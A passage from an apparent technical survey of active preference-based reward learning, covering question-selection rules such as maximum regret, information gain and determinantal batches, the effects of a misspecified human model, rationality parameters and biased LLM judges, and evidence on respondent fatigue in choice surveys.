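The evidence comes from simulations, with 200 runs of ten questions for each task. Wilde and colleagues compared the rule with information gain and measured how much worse the learned path was than the user's best one, as a fraction of the best path's cost or reward. The two rules did equally well on a driving task with four features. When the researchers added more features, information gain stalled after about six questions at a median error of about 5%, while the regret rule was close to zero after eight. In a navigation task with 19 weights,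 the regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. (That task had only 5 to 32 candidate paths, and five error-free yes/no answers are enough to single out one of 32.)

The regret questions were also easier to answer, since each option is the best one under one of the candidate rewards. In the driving task, simulated users had an average 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% for questions chosen by information gain.

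A further test supports measuring behaviour instead of weights. The researchers generated 200 wrong estimates for each of 40 simulated drivers and checked how well the error in one traffic scene predicted the error in others. The correlation was 0.92 for path error and 0.28 for weight error. In the navigation task, though, neither measure predicted anything, because each weight there concerned one area of the map.

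### Five rules in one library

By 2021, a designer had several rules to choose from. *APReL* implements five of them in a common framework:

| Rule | Which question it picks | What it aims to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | one whose answers all seem equally likely | the reward weights |
| Disagreement | the best trajectories for two weight vectors that are both likely and disagree strongly | the reward weights |
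| Information gain | one whose answer is uncertain to the robot but clear to the person | the reward weights |
| Maximum regret | the best trajectories for two likely weight vectors, where confusing them would be costly | the best trajectory |
| Thompson sampling | the best trajectories for weights drawn at random from the posterior | the best trajectory |

All five rules choose one question at a time. *APReL* justifies this by noting that planning a whole adaptive sequence is NP-hard, and does not appeal to any theorem about greedy selection. The paper describes the last two rules as more data-efficient when the goal is to find the best trajectory, but it does not test the five against each other.

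Disagreement, maximum regret and Thompson sampling all need a planner that can find the best trajectory for any given weights. *APReL* avoids that search by picking the best trajectory from a prepared set.

### Rewards that behave alike

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the focus on behaviour but removes the need for a planner. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors are alike in whatever respect matters. For instance, two vectors might count as alike if they rank trajectories the same way, even if their numbers differ.

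The robot cannot compare its estimate with the person's true weights, because it does not know them. Instead, it draws two weight vectors from its own posterior and checks how alike they are. If the prior and the choice model are correct, the true weights are effectively one more draw from the posterior, so on average the substitution costs nothing. The greedy rule picks the question after which two such draws will be most alike on average. The robot does not have to draw new samples for every possible answer, because the objective simplifies to

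maximise Σ E[ P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | w) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and the averages use the posterior before the question is asked. The program draws one set of samples, computes f for each pair, and reuses the values for every candidate question. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer.

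In the example with three merging speeds, let f be 1 if two weight vectors have the same best speed and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two sampled weight vectors agree with probability 0.33. The question "20 or 30?" raises this to 0.48 on average, and "25 or 30?" raises it to 0.54. This rule therefore picks "25 or 30?", the more informative question, whereas the rule based on removing mass from regions picked "20 or 30?".

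Ellis and colleagues also state that the 63% bound from 2010 applies if the expected likeness is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, but they note that the usual objectives in active reward learning are not adaptive submodular.

The simplest choice of f, which counts two draws as alike only if they name the same concern, already fails the requirement that a question's gain never grows as answers come in. For the earlier passenger, who cares about comfort (probability 0.9), speed (0.05) or fuel (0.05), the fuel question at first raises the chance of agreement by 0.09, but by 0.50 once an answer has ruled out comfort. The gain grows because the posterior is again rescaled. Edge cutting does not rescale, and under it the gain of the fuel question falls from 0.050 to 0.0025. A designer who wants the proof could therefore use edge cutting with behaviours as the classes, but would have to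 handle noise by adding extra copies of every hypothesis.

The experiments test rewards learned in one setting and used in another. In the first, simulated people judged trajectories with 15 features, and the researchers tested the learned reward in a setting where ten of those features had a different distribution. In the second, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the reward. In the third, the researchers learned a measure of writing quality from comments in a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new rules beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%.

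In the Reddit experiment, a rule aimed at matching a projection of the trajectory rewards at first scored better on that measure than a rule aimed at predicting answers, but eventually scored worse. Ellis and colleagues suggest that greedy selection may be the cause, or that some measures suit some settings better.

### Waiting for the next question

A well-chosen question doesn't help if the person gives up waiting for it. Participants in a 2019 study by Palan and colleagues, whose robot composed each question from scratch, complained about the wait. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reports that composing one question using information gain took an average of 36 seconds in the driving task and 146 seconds for the simulated swimming robot. At those speeds, 60 questions would take 36 minutes and 2.4 hours, respectively. For a mobile robot's arm, the search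 did not finish in a reasonable time.

The remedy is again to score a pool of 500,000 random questions and choose ten at once, but with a more principled way of keeping the ten different. A *determinantal point process* is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members are unlike each other. Let qᵢ be the information gain of question i, and let the similarity of two questions be

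Sᵢⱼ = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between them in feature space and σ sets the scale. Leaving out a tuning exponent, the method fills a matrix with the entries qᵢ · Sᵢⱼ · qⱼ and scores a batch by the determinant of its part of the matrix. For a batch of two, this is

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − S₁₂²)

The last factor is 0.98 for questions 2σ apart and 0.01 for questions σ/10 apart. Two nearly identical questions therefore score about a hundredth as much as two distinct questions with the same information gains.

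There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from the 200 most informative, and finding the batch with the largest determinant is NP-hard. The program instead builds the batch greedily, adding whichever question raises the determinant most, and takes about 3.3 seconds per question in both the driving and the swimming task. Known bounds for this greedy method are very weak. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* presents a slower algorithm with a better bound, but it still guarantees only a determinant within a factor of eᵏ of the largest for a batch of k questions, or about 22,000 for a batch of ten. The determinant is also only a stand-in for the information in the batch. The 2018 batch theorem does not apply here because it concerns volume removal.

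The case for determinantal batches is therefore experimental. The researchers simulated 100 people per task across five tasks, all answering without error. In four tasks, learning was significantly faster with determinantal batches than with any other way of choosing a batch. Successive elimination did best in the fifth, lunar landing. Learning was also much faster with determinantal batches than with random questions over the first four minutes of computing time, although the paper shows this only as curves. The paper's study with human participants used successive elimination and volume removal, so only simulations support the determinantal method.

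### Rewards beyond weighted sums

All the methods so far work best when an engineer has supplied good features. In the merging example, the car could learn a preferred speed only because the engineer included −x²/2. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) lets the reward be almost any smooth function of a few features. Its example is a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets of different values. A weighted sum might need a separate feature for the distance to each target, but the paper's method needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

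A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the rewards of any set of trajectories as jointly normal, and the rewards of trajectories with similar features as strongly correlated. An answer about 25 and 30 mph therefore also changes the estimated reward of 26 mph. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero. They model choices with a *probit* curve, which closely resembles the Boltzmann curve but uses the normal distribution.

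After a comparison, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. The program approximates it with a Gaussian process centred on the most probable reward function, with a spread that matches the posterior's curvature there. This is called the *Laplace approximation*. The program then picks the question with the highest information gain. Information gain already had no adaptive guarantee, and this method adds another approximation, so its support has to come from experiments too. For computational reasons, the method also works only with a small number of features.

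Neural networks can take raw states as input, but they have far too many parameters for exact Bayesian updates. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those two layers alone have 4,096 weights, and tracking how the uncertainties in them are related would take a table of nearly 17 million numbers. Their method, Preference EKF, instead restricts the parameters θ to

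θ = A·z + θ*

where z has only 200 coordinates, so the table shrinks to 40,000 numbers. The program first trains the network on eight answers. The final parameters become θ*, and the matrix A contains the main directions in which the parameters moved during training.

The method then tracks z with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool for following a hidden quantity, such as the position of an aircraft, through noisy measurements. The filter stores a best guess for z and a table of uncertainties, and updates both after every answer:

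new guess = old guess + K · (answer − predicted probability)

The answer counts as 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. The gain K sets the size and direction of the step, and depends on the current uncertainty and on how much the predicted probability p would change with z. That change is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction therefore changes the guess very little, although it would count as strong evidence in an exact update. Each answer also narrows the uncertainty in only one direction, so 60 answers leave at least 140 of the 200 directions as uncertain as before.

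The filter is fast because it uses each answer once and never retrains on old ones. A run of 60 questions took 12 minutes, compared with about 13 hours for a method that explores the last layer's weights by a long random walk. To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a network, and computes the information gain over a pool of 150,000 questions. Zhou and Bıyık do not prove that the chosen questions are near-optimal.

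### Chosen questions against random ones

The two papers by Wilde and colleagues and the one by Ellis and colleagues compare their rules with volume removal or information gain, but not with random questions. They show that one active rule beats another without measuring how much either improves on choosing questions at random. Zhou and Bıyık did include random questions. They tested five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, including running, maze navigation and spinning a pen in a robot hand. Each method used 60 questions, chosen either by information gain or at random, and about 5 to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong.

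They scored each run by how well it predicted new answers throughout learning, using the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve. The table shows how much choosing questions actively improved this score on average, and how much higher active Preference EKF scored than the active version of each other method.

| Method | Gain from active questions | p-value of the gain | Lead of Preference EKF |
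|---|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Random walk over the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |

Active selection significantly helped three of the five methods, the ensemble most of all. It did not significantly help the method that performed best. By subtraction, Preference EKF with random questions was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. In these tasks, improving how a method learned from the answers helped more than choosing better questions.

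Zhou and Bıyık also tried two other selection rules, but information gain was the only rule under which all five methods did at least about as well with chosen questions as with random ones. They then trained control policies on the rewards the active methods had learned. The policies from all five methods performed about equally well, and either matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

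## 2021 to 2026: when the assumed model of the person is wrong

In most of the simulations so far, the simulated people answered according to the same kind of model that the robot used to interpret them. Real people may not. An engineer might leave out a feature that matters to the passenger, or assume that faster is always better when the passenger stops caring above 30 mph. These are cases of *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the assumed reward and choice model matches how the person answers. (A tired person, whose choice model changes during the session, raises further problems.)

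Every expected gain in the proofs is calculated from the assumed model of the person, so a wrong model undermines them. The guarantees also matter much less, because a robot can ask questions that are near-optimal by its own measure and still learn the wrong reward. The questions it asks also affect which wrong reward it learns.

### The learned reward depends on the questions

Suppose a system asks n questions, and question q makes up a share Q(q) of them. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior at w is the logarithm of the prior plus the log-probability of each answer under w, up to a constant. As n grows, the answers swamp the prior, and the average log-probability approaches

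Σ Q(q) · E[ log P(answer | q, w) ]

where E averages over how the person really answers. The posterior piles up on the w that makes this sum largest. That is also the w that makes

Σ Q(q) · D(q, w)

smallest, where D(q, w) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the person's real answer probabilities for q and the ones the model predicts under w. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise.

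If the model is correct, the true w makes every term zero, so the posterior concentrates on it whatever the shares are, provided the questions are varied enough to single it out. If the model is wrong, no w makes every term zero, so the posterior concentrates on a compromise that fits the questions the selection rule chooses often more closely than those it chooses rarely.

A passenger's utility might rise by 2 for every extra 5 mph between 20 and 30 mph, and stay flat from 30 to 40. The software assumes a single slope w per 5 mph over the whole range, and asks only about speeds 5 mph apart. Below 30 mph the passenger picks the faster option 88% of the time, which fits w = 2. Above 30 mph they pick each option half the time, which fits w = 0. If half the questions come from each part of the range, the passenger picks the faster option 69% of the time, and the best fit is w = 0.80.

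Under the software's model, "20 or 25?" and "35 or 40?" are equally informative, because the utility difference is w in both. A program that breaks ties by taking the first question on its list will always select "20 or 25?" and estimate a slope of 2. If the list is reversed, it will always select "35 or 40?" and estimate a slope of 0. Under the model, both plans collect as much information as the best plan. But after 100 answers about 35 and 40 mph, the standard error of the slope is 0.2, so the posterior nearly rules out the slope that is correct for half the range.

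The mistake affects how the car drives. Suppose each extra 5 mph also adds a known fuel cost of 0.5 units, which the comparisons leave out. The passenger's best speed is then 30 mph.

| Questions asked | Learned slope | Speed the car picks | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 mph only | 2 | 40 mph | 1 |
| Half below, half above | 0.80 | 40 mph | 1 |
| Above 30 mph only | 0 | 20 mph | 3 |

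A single slope always gives one end of the range the highest score, so no choice of questions would reliably lead this software to 30 mph. The choice still matters, because a bad one triples the loss.

The 2010 theorem allows for a wrong prior over answer sheets by weakening the 63% guarantee to 1 − e^(−c/d), which shrinks quickly as the prior gets worse. Suppose there are ten questions, and the model puts every utility difference at 1 when it is really 2. Then c/d is e^(−10), and the guarantee drops to less than 0.005%, which would still refer to the volume removed under the wrong model.

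### Active learning bias

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) measured how much damage this does. *Active learning bias* is the prediction error a system adds by choosing its own data, compared with the best-fitting version of the same model.

They began with regression, where the problem is easy to see. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range, and for this kind of model the choice does not depend on the measurements. So if the truth is a curve, no result will redirect the system to the middle. For the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, the line through the two ends has six times the mean squared error of the best line. Those two lines differ only in height, which comparisons could not reveal. With comparisons, the harm is in the slope, as it was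 for the passenger. In 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each, measurements chosen to be informative did better than random ones when the model allowed for the curve and worse when it did not.

The second test used choices and greedy information gain, and so comes close to reward learning. Simulated people chose between a gamble, with one possible gain and one possible loss, and no change. The system assumed that they followed expected utility theory, with a single unknown number α:

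value of the gamble = p · gain^α − (1 − p) · loss^α

where p is the probability of the gain. It turned this value into a choice probability with the Boltzmann formula. The system had 200 gambles to choose from and asked 100 questions, and the researchers then scored its predictions for all 200 gambles, averaging over 1,000 simulations.

When the people did follow expected utility theory, choosing questions by information gain and choosing them at random both led to nearly the best possible score, but information gain did so sooner. The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. These simulated people distorted probabilities and gave losses up to twice the weight of gains. No value of α could reproduce their choices. Choosing questions by information gain now gave systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random.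 The bias was generally larger in simulations where the model fitted worse, although the relationship was looser than in regression.

Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise reduces the bias. In the gamble test, they cut the assumed sensitivity to value from 1 to 0.1, while the simulated people kept a sensitivity of 1. At a value difference of 2, this lowers the model's predicted chance that a person picks the better option from 88% to 55%, so each answer counts as weaker evidence.

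It is less clear that this would help a robot. In the regression test, the researchers also kept the measurements chosen under low noise and raised only the noise used for fitting. The bias fell by almost as much, so the benefit came from how the system interpreted the data. But in a linear regression on given data, the assumed noise hardly moves the fitted line, except by changing how strongly the prior pulls on it. A tenfold increase in the assumed noise, however, cuts the penalty for a wrong prediction a hundredfold. Much of the improvement may therefore come from less confident predictions rather than a better line, and a robot that acts only on its best estimate would gain little from that.

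### Missing features and moral choices

A feature missing from the model can distort the learned weights of the features it includes. Suppose a passenger likes speed (weight 1) and dislikes cabin noise (weight −2), but the software has no feature for noise. If each unit of speed in the questions comes with one unit of noise, the software learns a weight of 1 − 2 = −1 for speed, as if the passenger preferred to go slowly. If each unit of speed comes with only a quarter of a unit of noise, it learns 0.5. The selection rule can therefore change the sign of the learned weight through the trajectories it favours.

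*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested several such failures on moral questions, including which of two patients should receive a kidney. A weighted sum is a doubtful model of these judgments because someone might, for instance, give more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young.

They simulated 50 people per setting, who answered between 5 and 50 comparisons of cases with 3 to 15 features. The system always fitted a weighted sum and then predicted 1,000 new comparisons. It chose its questions at random, by information gain, or by picking the comparison closest to its current decision boundary. The table compares information gain with random questions.

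| How the simulated person chose | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| By if-then rules (a small decision tree) | Marginally better with many features; similar or worse with few |
| With feature weights that depend on other features | Better only when such interactions were much fewer than the features |
| Using features the system lacked | The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage |
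| By a weighted sum, plus noise in the utility difference | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| By a weighted sum whose weights varied from question to question | About the same at almost every noise level |

The last two rows both describe noisy people, but only one kind of noise removes the advantage, probably because the choice of question affects the two kinds differently. If noise of a fixed size is added to the utility difference, the system can get clearer answers by asking about options that are further apart. If the weights themselves vary, the noise grows in proportion to the distance between the options in feature space. Doubling that distance then doubles both the utility difference and the noise, so the person errs just as often. A rule that selects questions because the usual model predicts clear answers therefore won't get clearer answers from this person.

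In these simulations, large errors in the model mostly made active selection useless, and only sometimes made it worse than asking random questions. Keswani and colleagues recommend using active learning cautiously rather than abandoning it.

Comparisons do avoid one source of misspecification, because the robot chooses the options the person compares and so knows what they were. A robot that learns from a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) shows that a wrong guess can lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it learned a badly wrong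 reward.

### The wrong level of rationality

The Boltzmann model's *rationality parameter* β, which the formulas so far have fixed at 1, multiplies the utility difference. A person with β = 0 answers at random, and a person with a very large β almost never errs. For comparisons alone, a wrong β can be harmless. Only the product of β and w affects the answers, so software that sets β to twice its true value will learn weights half as large and still rank every trajectory correctly. The value of β matters if the software fixes the overall size of the weights, or if one reward has to explain several kinds of feedback with different error rates.

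Both conditions hold in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022). Their robot learned the values of four colours of squares on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step it could ask for a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop, in which the person halts the robot partway along its route. It chose the request that was expected to give the most information.

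The robot uses the parameter β both to choose a request and to interpret the response. The researchers supplied the correct values at both steps, at one, or at neither. In their main test, the simulated person compared very reliably (β = 10), stopped the robot fairly sensibly (β = 1) and gave almost random demonstrations (β = 0.1), while the default robot assumed β = 1 for all three kinds of feedback. Correct values were particularly important for choosing requests, because they steer the robot towards comparisons.

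In another test the default was 10, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. This time, correct values mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing it. The default robot already asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable feedback, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true reward puts A ahead of B by 1, and the person picks B by mistake. Under the true reward, the model gives this choice a probability of 27% if β = 1, but only 0.005% if β = 10. At β = 10, this single mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 22,000 towards a reward that puts B ahead by 1.

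Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that underestimating β is safe when the person never errs, but it relies on the true reward remaining a best fit to the answers, which isn't always the case. A passenger who mildly prefers 30 mph to 20 (w = 0.1) and never errs will always say "30". With β = 1, the model gives that answer a probability of 55% under w = 0.1 and 88% under w = 1, so the wrong weight fits better. The simulations are better evidence that underestimating β is safe, because the robot's behaviour was hardly any worse even though its weights became less accurate.

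The researchers then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The robot estimated β from the feedback on four of the rewards and learned the fifth. Using the estimated β instead of assuming β = 1 significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which the researchers had deliberately made difficult, and from an actively chosen mix of demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. Calibrating β may therefore not be worthwhile for a robot that only asks for comparisons.

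A simulation in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) is also reassuring. The method chooses both which pair of replies to ask about and which annotator to ask, so it relies on an estimate of each annotator's β. The true values lay between 0 and 2. The researchers added random errors of up to 1, 2 or 3 during selection, and the resulting policy's quality remained stable. When errors went up to 3, they averaged 1.5, which was larger than the average true value.

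The test was easy in some respects. All the errors were upward, and the paper mentions errors only in the selection rule, not in the interpretation of the answers. The assumed reward was also correct, which probably explains much of the result. If the true weights make every term of the divergence sum equal zero, a poor choice of questions wastes some answers but doesn't change what the system eventually learns. Liu and colleagues warn that the learned reward may be biased if the features cannot represent what people want.

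### Biases that stop cancelling

Selection can also bring out errors that would otherwise cancel. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that stand in for human annotators. Suppose such a judge picks the longer of two replies 10 percentage points too often for coding questions and 10 points too rarely for poems. Over an equal mix of the two, the errors cancel. But if the selection rule scores coding questions as more informative and selects only those, the learned reward will favor longer replies more than people do.

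Let δ be the judge's error on a comparison, X the difference in features between the two replies, and ω the number of times as often the selection rule picks that comparison as it occurs in the ordinary mix. The bias that reaches the reward estimate is

bias after selection = bias in the ordinary mix + E[ (ω − 1) · δ · X ]

where E averages over the ordinary mix. With a length difference of 1, the coding questions have ω = 2 and δ = 0.1, and the poems have ω = 0 and δ = −0.1. The bias rises from 0 to 0.1. Checking the judge against people on an ordinary sample would not have revealed it.

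Their remedy is to estimate the judge's bias together with the human reward, and to value each question only for what it adds about the reward once the bias is allowed for. With one reward weight and one bias weight, the useful information falls from A to

A − C²/D

where A is the information about the reward weight, D is the information about the bias weight, and C measures how far the two affect the answers in the same way. If they always have the same effect, C² equals AD and the judge's answers are worth nothing by themselves, however informative they looked.

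Du and colleagues tested this on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbot replies, with 17 judges and 15 budgets. Their design reduced the average loss in policy quality by 29.1% compared with an otherwise identical design that ignored the judge's bias when choosing questions. Their design needs some trusted human answers and a good description of how judges err. They also show that errors in that description can make their design do worse than the other.

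### Random questions, reweighting and better models

An obvious precaution is to ask some questions at random, and Sloman and colleagues suggest exploratory trials of this kind. A bound by Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, helps to show what this achieves. They split the squared prediction error of a learned model into three parts:

error = misspecification + estimation + 2 · interaction

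Misspecification is the gap between the truth and the best-fitting model, and more data cannot close it. Estimation is the gap between that model and the learned one. The interaction is negative when these two errors point in opposite directions and partly offset each other.

Their upper bound on the total is proportional to the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurs in the training data. A purely greedy rule may never ask about some situations, which makes the ratio infinite and the bound empty. If one question in five is a random draw from the situations that the robot will face, the ratio cannot exceed 5. (The theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it does not strictly cover a rule that reacts to answers.)

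A bound of this kind limits the damage but doesn't remove the bias. If the software that asked only about speeds above 30 mph instead draws one question in five at random from the whole range, 10% of its questions concern the lower speeds. The learned slope rises from 0 to 0.15, and the car still drives at 20 mph.

Reweighting the answers helps more. If the two halves of the range matter equally, each answer about the lower speeds should count 5 times and each answer about the higher speeds 0.56 times. The learned slope is then 0.80, the same as if the software had asked about both halves equally often. The estimate is less precise, however, because 100 answers weighted this way give only about as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones. The random questions are still essential, because reweighting cannot make up for questions the software never asked.

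Tang and colleagues go further and build a selection rule, R-IDeA, that scores each candidate on how informative it is, how well it represents later use, and how much it offsets the model's error. In their experiments, it did better than rules that used either or both of the first two scores. The theory behind the third score is less convincing, because a negative interaction lowers the error in the exact formula, but a negative interaction on the training data raises the upper bound.

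Two other recent proposals change how the system values a question. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the model's answer probabilities with a loss function chosen to be less sensitive to a wrong model, and derives a matching version of information gain. This method performs about as well as the ordinary one when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats selection as a game against an opponent who picks the true answer probabilities to make the question as uninformative as possible. The method has to limit how far those probabilities can be from the model's, because otherwise the opponent would make the answers independent of w and every question would be worthless. Someone has to set this limit in advance, which is difficult because it is hard to know how wrong the model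 might be.

A more flexible reward addresses the cause directly, though it needs more answers. If the software in the speed example used one slope below 30 mph and another above it, it could match the passenger exactly, and the mix of questions would no longer affect the final estimate as long as it covered both ranges. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which also chose questions actively, a linear reward stopped improving at more than 10% wrong predictions, while a Gaussian process continued to improve.

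### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

Active selection can help correct for a wrong model of the person if the system can identify where the model is wrong. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a case in which two possible rewards differ only in a small share of situations, and people's answers are systematically biased there. Answers about other situations don't help distinguish the two rewards, so the system wastes most of its questions unless it can recognise the affected situations and concentrate on them.

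*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that start from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. A standard method assumes that the person attended equally to everything, so it infers that distance from people hardly matters. It then has to use its first questions to correct that error.

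The new method first sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It detects the poorly taught ones from the variation in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to flag the irrelevant ones. It then builds a new prior, which

- keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features;
- is flat for the poorly taught ones, as if the robot had seen no demonstrations;
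- stays close to zero for the irrelevant ones.

After that, ordinary greedy information gain picks questions about the poorly taught features, because most of the uncertainty is there. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on when answering.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup, with one or two poorly taught features, the new prior led to a reward 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full prior. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly taught features.

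Twelve people then answered ten questions per task with and without the new prior, and with and without the explanation. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, although participants showed no significant preference for them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

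The simulations seem to show the same difficulty. A person who thinks only about distance from people gives no information about how to weigh that distance against distance from the laptop. When the robot combined explanations with the standard prior, learning levelled off below the level the standard method reached without explanations. With the new prior and one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

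The user study also gave the robot the correct sorting of features into well taught and poorly taught. In practice, a robot that wrongly labels a feature as poorly taught discards good evidence and has to relearn that weight from comparisons. The method can also sort only the features on its list, so a robot with no feature for distance from people would never ask about it.

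## Tired and changing respondents: when the order of questions matters

People who answer dozens of questions may get tired, get better at the task or change their minds. Their answer to a question then depends on when the system asks it. The 2010 theorem does not cover this case, even if the system starts with a correct model of the person.

### The step that fails

The proof of the greedy guarantee compares the best plan run on its own with the same plan run after the greedy questions. It assumes that the person's answer to each question is fixed in advance, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. If the greedy questions tire the person, the best plan's questions get worse answers than they would have if asked first, and the comparison fails.

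A partial repair works if tiredness depends only on the number of questions asked so far and the system knows how quickly the person tires. The answer sheet can then list an answer for every pair of query and position, such as the answer to query 12 if it comes fifth. For example, after the first four greedy answers, the best plan's fifth question would have gained no more than the fifth greedy question did, and by adaptive submodularity further answers cannot raise its gain. Summed over all positions, the best plan's questions could add at most as much value as the greedy questions already have. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least half the value of the best plan.

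Volume removal meets the conditions for this 50% guarantee, but it is a poor objective when respondents are tired, because it counts their random answers as progress.

If tiredness also depends on how hard the earlier questions were, the larger answer sheet fails too, because the answer to query 12 when it is asked fifth depends on which four questions came before it.

### Two orders, two totals

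The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a fresh person follows the Boltzmann model, and after twenty questions their sensitivity to reward has fallen to 37% of its starting value. A utility difference of 2 now affects their choice as a difference of 0.74 did at the start, so their error rate rises from 12% to 32%. With two equally likely candidates that have opposite preferences, an answer carries:

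| Utility difference | Fresh person | Tired person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.84 bits |

Tiredness makes the answer to the close question much less informative but barely affects the clear one. Suppose the two questions concern unrelated weights, and the system asks one at the start and the other twenty questions later. The two answers provide 1.09 bits in total if the clear question comes first, and 1.31 bits if the close question does. Greedy selection asks the clear question first because it has the higher immediate gain, so it gets the lower total.

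A hard early question can do much more damage. Suppose the system may ask ten questions, each about a separate weight. One available question compares two long, cluttered videos. It provides 0.50 bits but cuts the person's sensitivity to 37% for the rest of the session. The others provide 0.47 bits each and don't tire the person. Greedy selection asks the video question first and collects about 1.3 bits in all, while ten ordinary questions would have provided 4.7. That is 28% of the best total, well below 63%. If the first question exhausted the person completely, the share would approach zero as the session got longer, so no fixed percentage can be guaranteed in general.

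Giving the software a correct model of fatigue does not solve this, because it still compares 0.50 bits with 0.47 when it makes its first choice. The harm appears only in the gains from later questions, which a greedy rule never calculates.

### What repeated-choice surveys found

The best evidence on how answers change over a session comes from *stated-choice experiments*, surveys that repeatedly ask people to choose between described options. In *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, Bradley and Daly (1994) analysed 2,929 choices by 243 people between Dutch train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. The first question had an obvious answer, so they measured sensitivity relative to the second. Sensitivity fell to 63% by the tenth answer and 37% by the twelfth, so these people became as tired as those in the illustration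 after just over half as many questions. Bradley and Daly advised against asking more than about ten.

Some of that decline may not be due to fatigue. The software stopped once it could infer a person's full ranking of nine options, which took between 10 and 16 choices. The last answers therefore come only from people whose ranking it could not yet infer, and these people may have been less consistent from the start.

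Later studies disagree. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people about high-speed internet services. Online respondents' answers got worse as the survey went on, while mail respondents' answers stayed consistent.

Daly returned to the question in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which analysed five surveys with about 7,200 respondents in four countries. Each person made between 8 and 16 choices, in random order. None of the surveys showed a clear downward trend in sensitivity, and some showed the opposite. In one sample of 1,110 people asked about an Atlanta toll road, sensitivity was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first. The one sharp fall, between the first and second questions in a Danish sample, arose because many people had picked the left-hand option the first time. Hess and colleagues suggest that the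 1994 survey may have tired or bored people by showing them the same few options repeatedly. Some earlier studies they review found that answers improve over the first six to ten questions before fatigue sets in.

*Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments* (Jiang, Penn and Hu, 2025) found no significant learning or fatigue in three sets of two-option choices, whether the choices were real or hypothetical.

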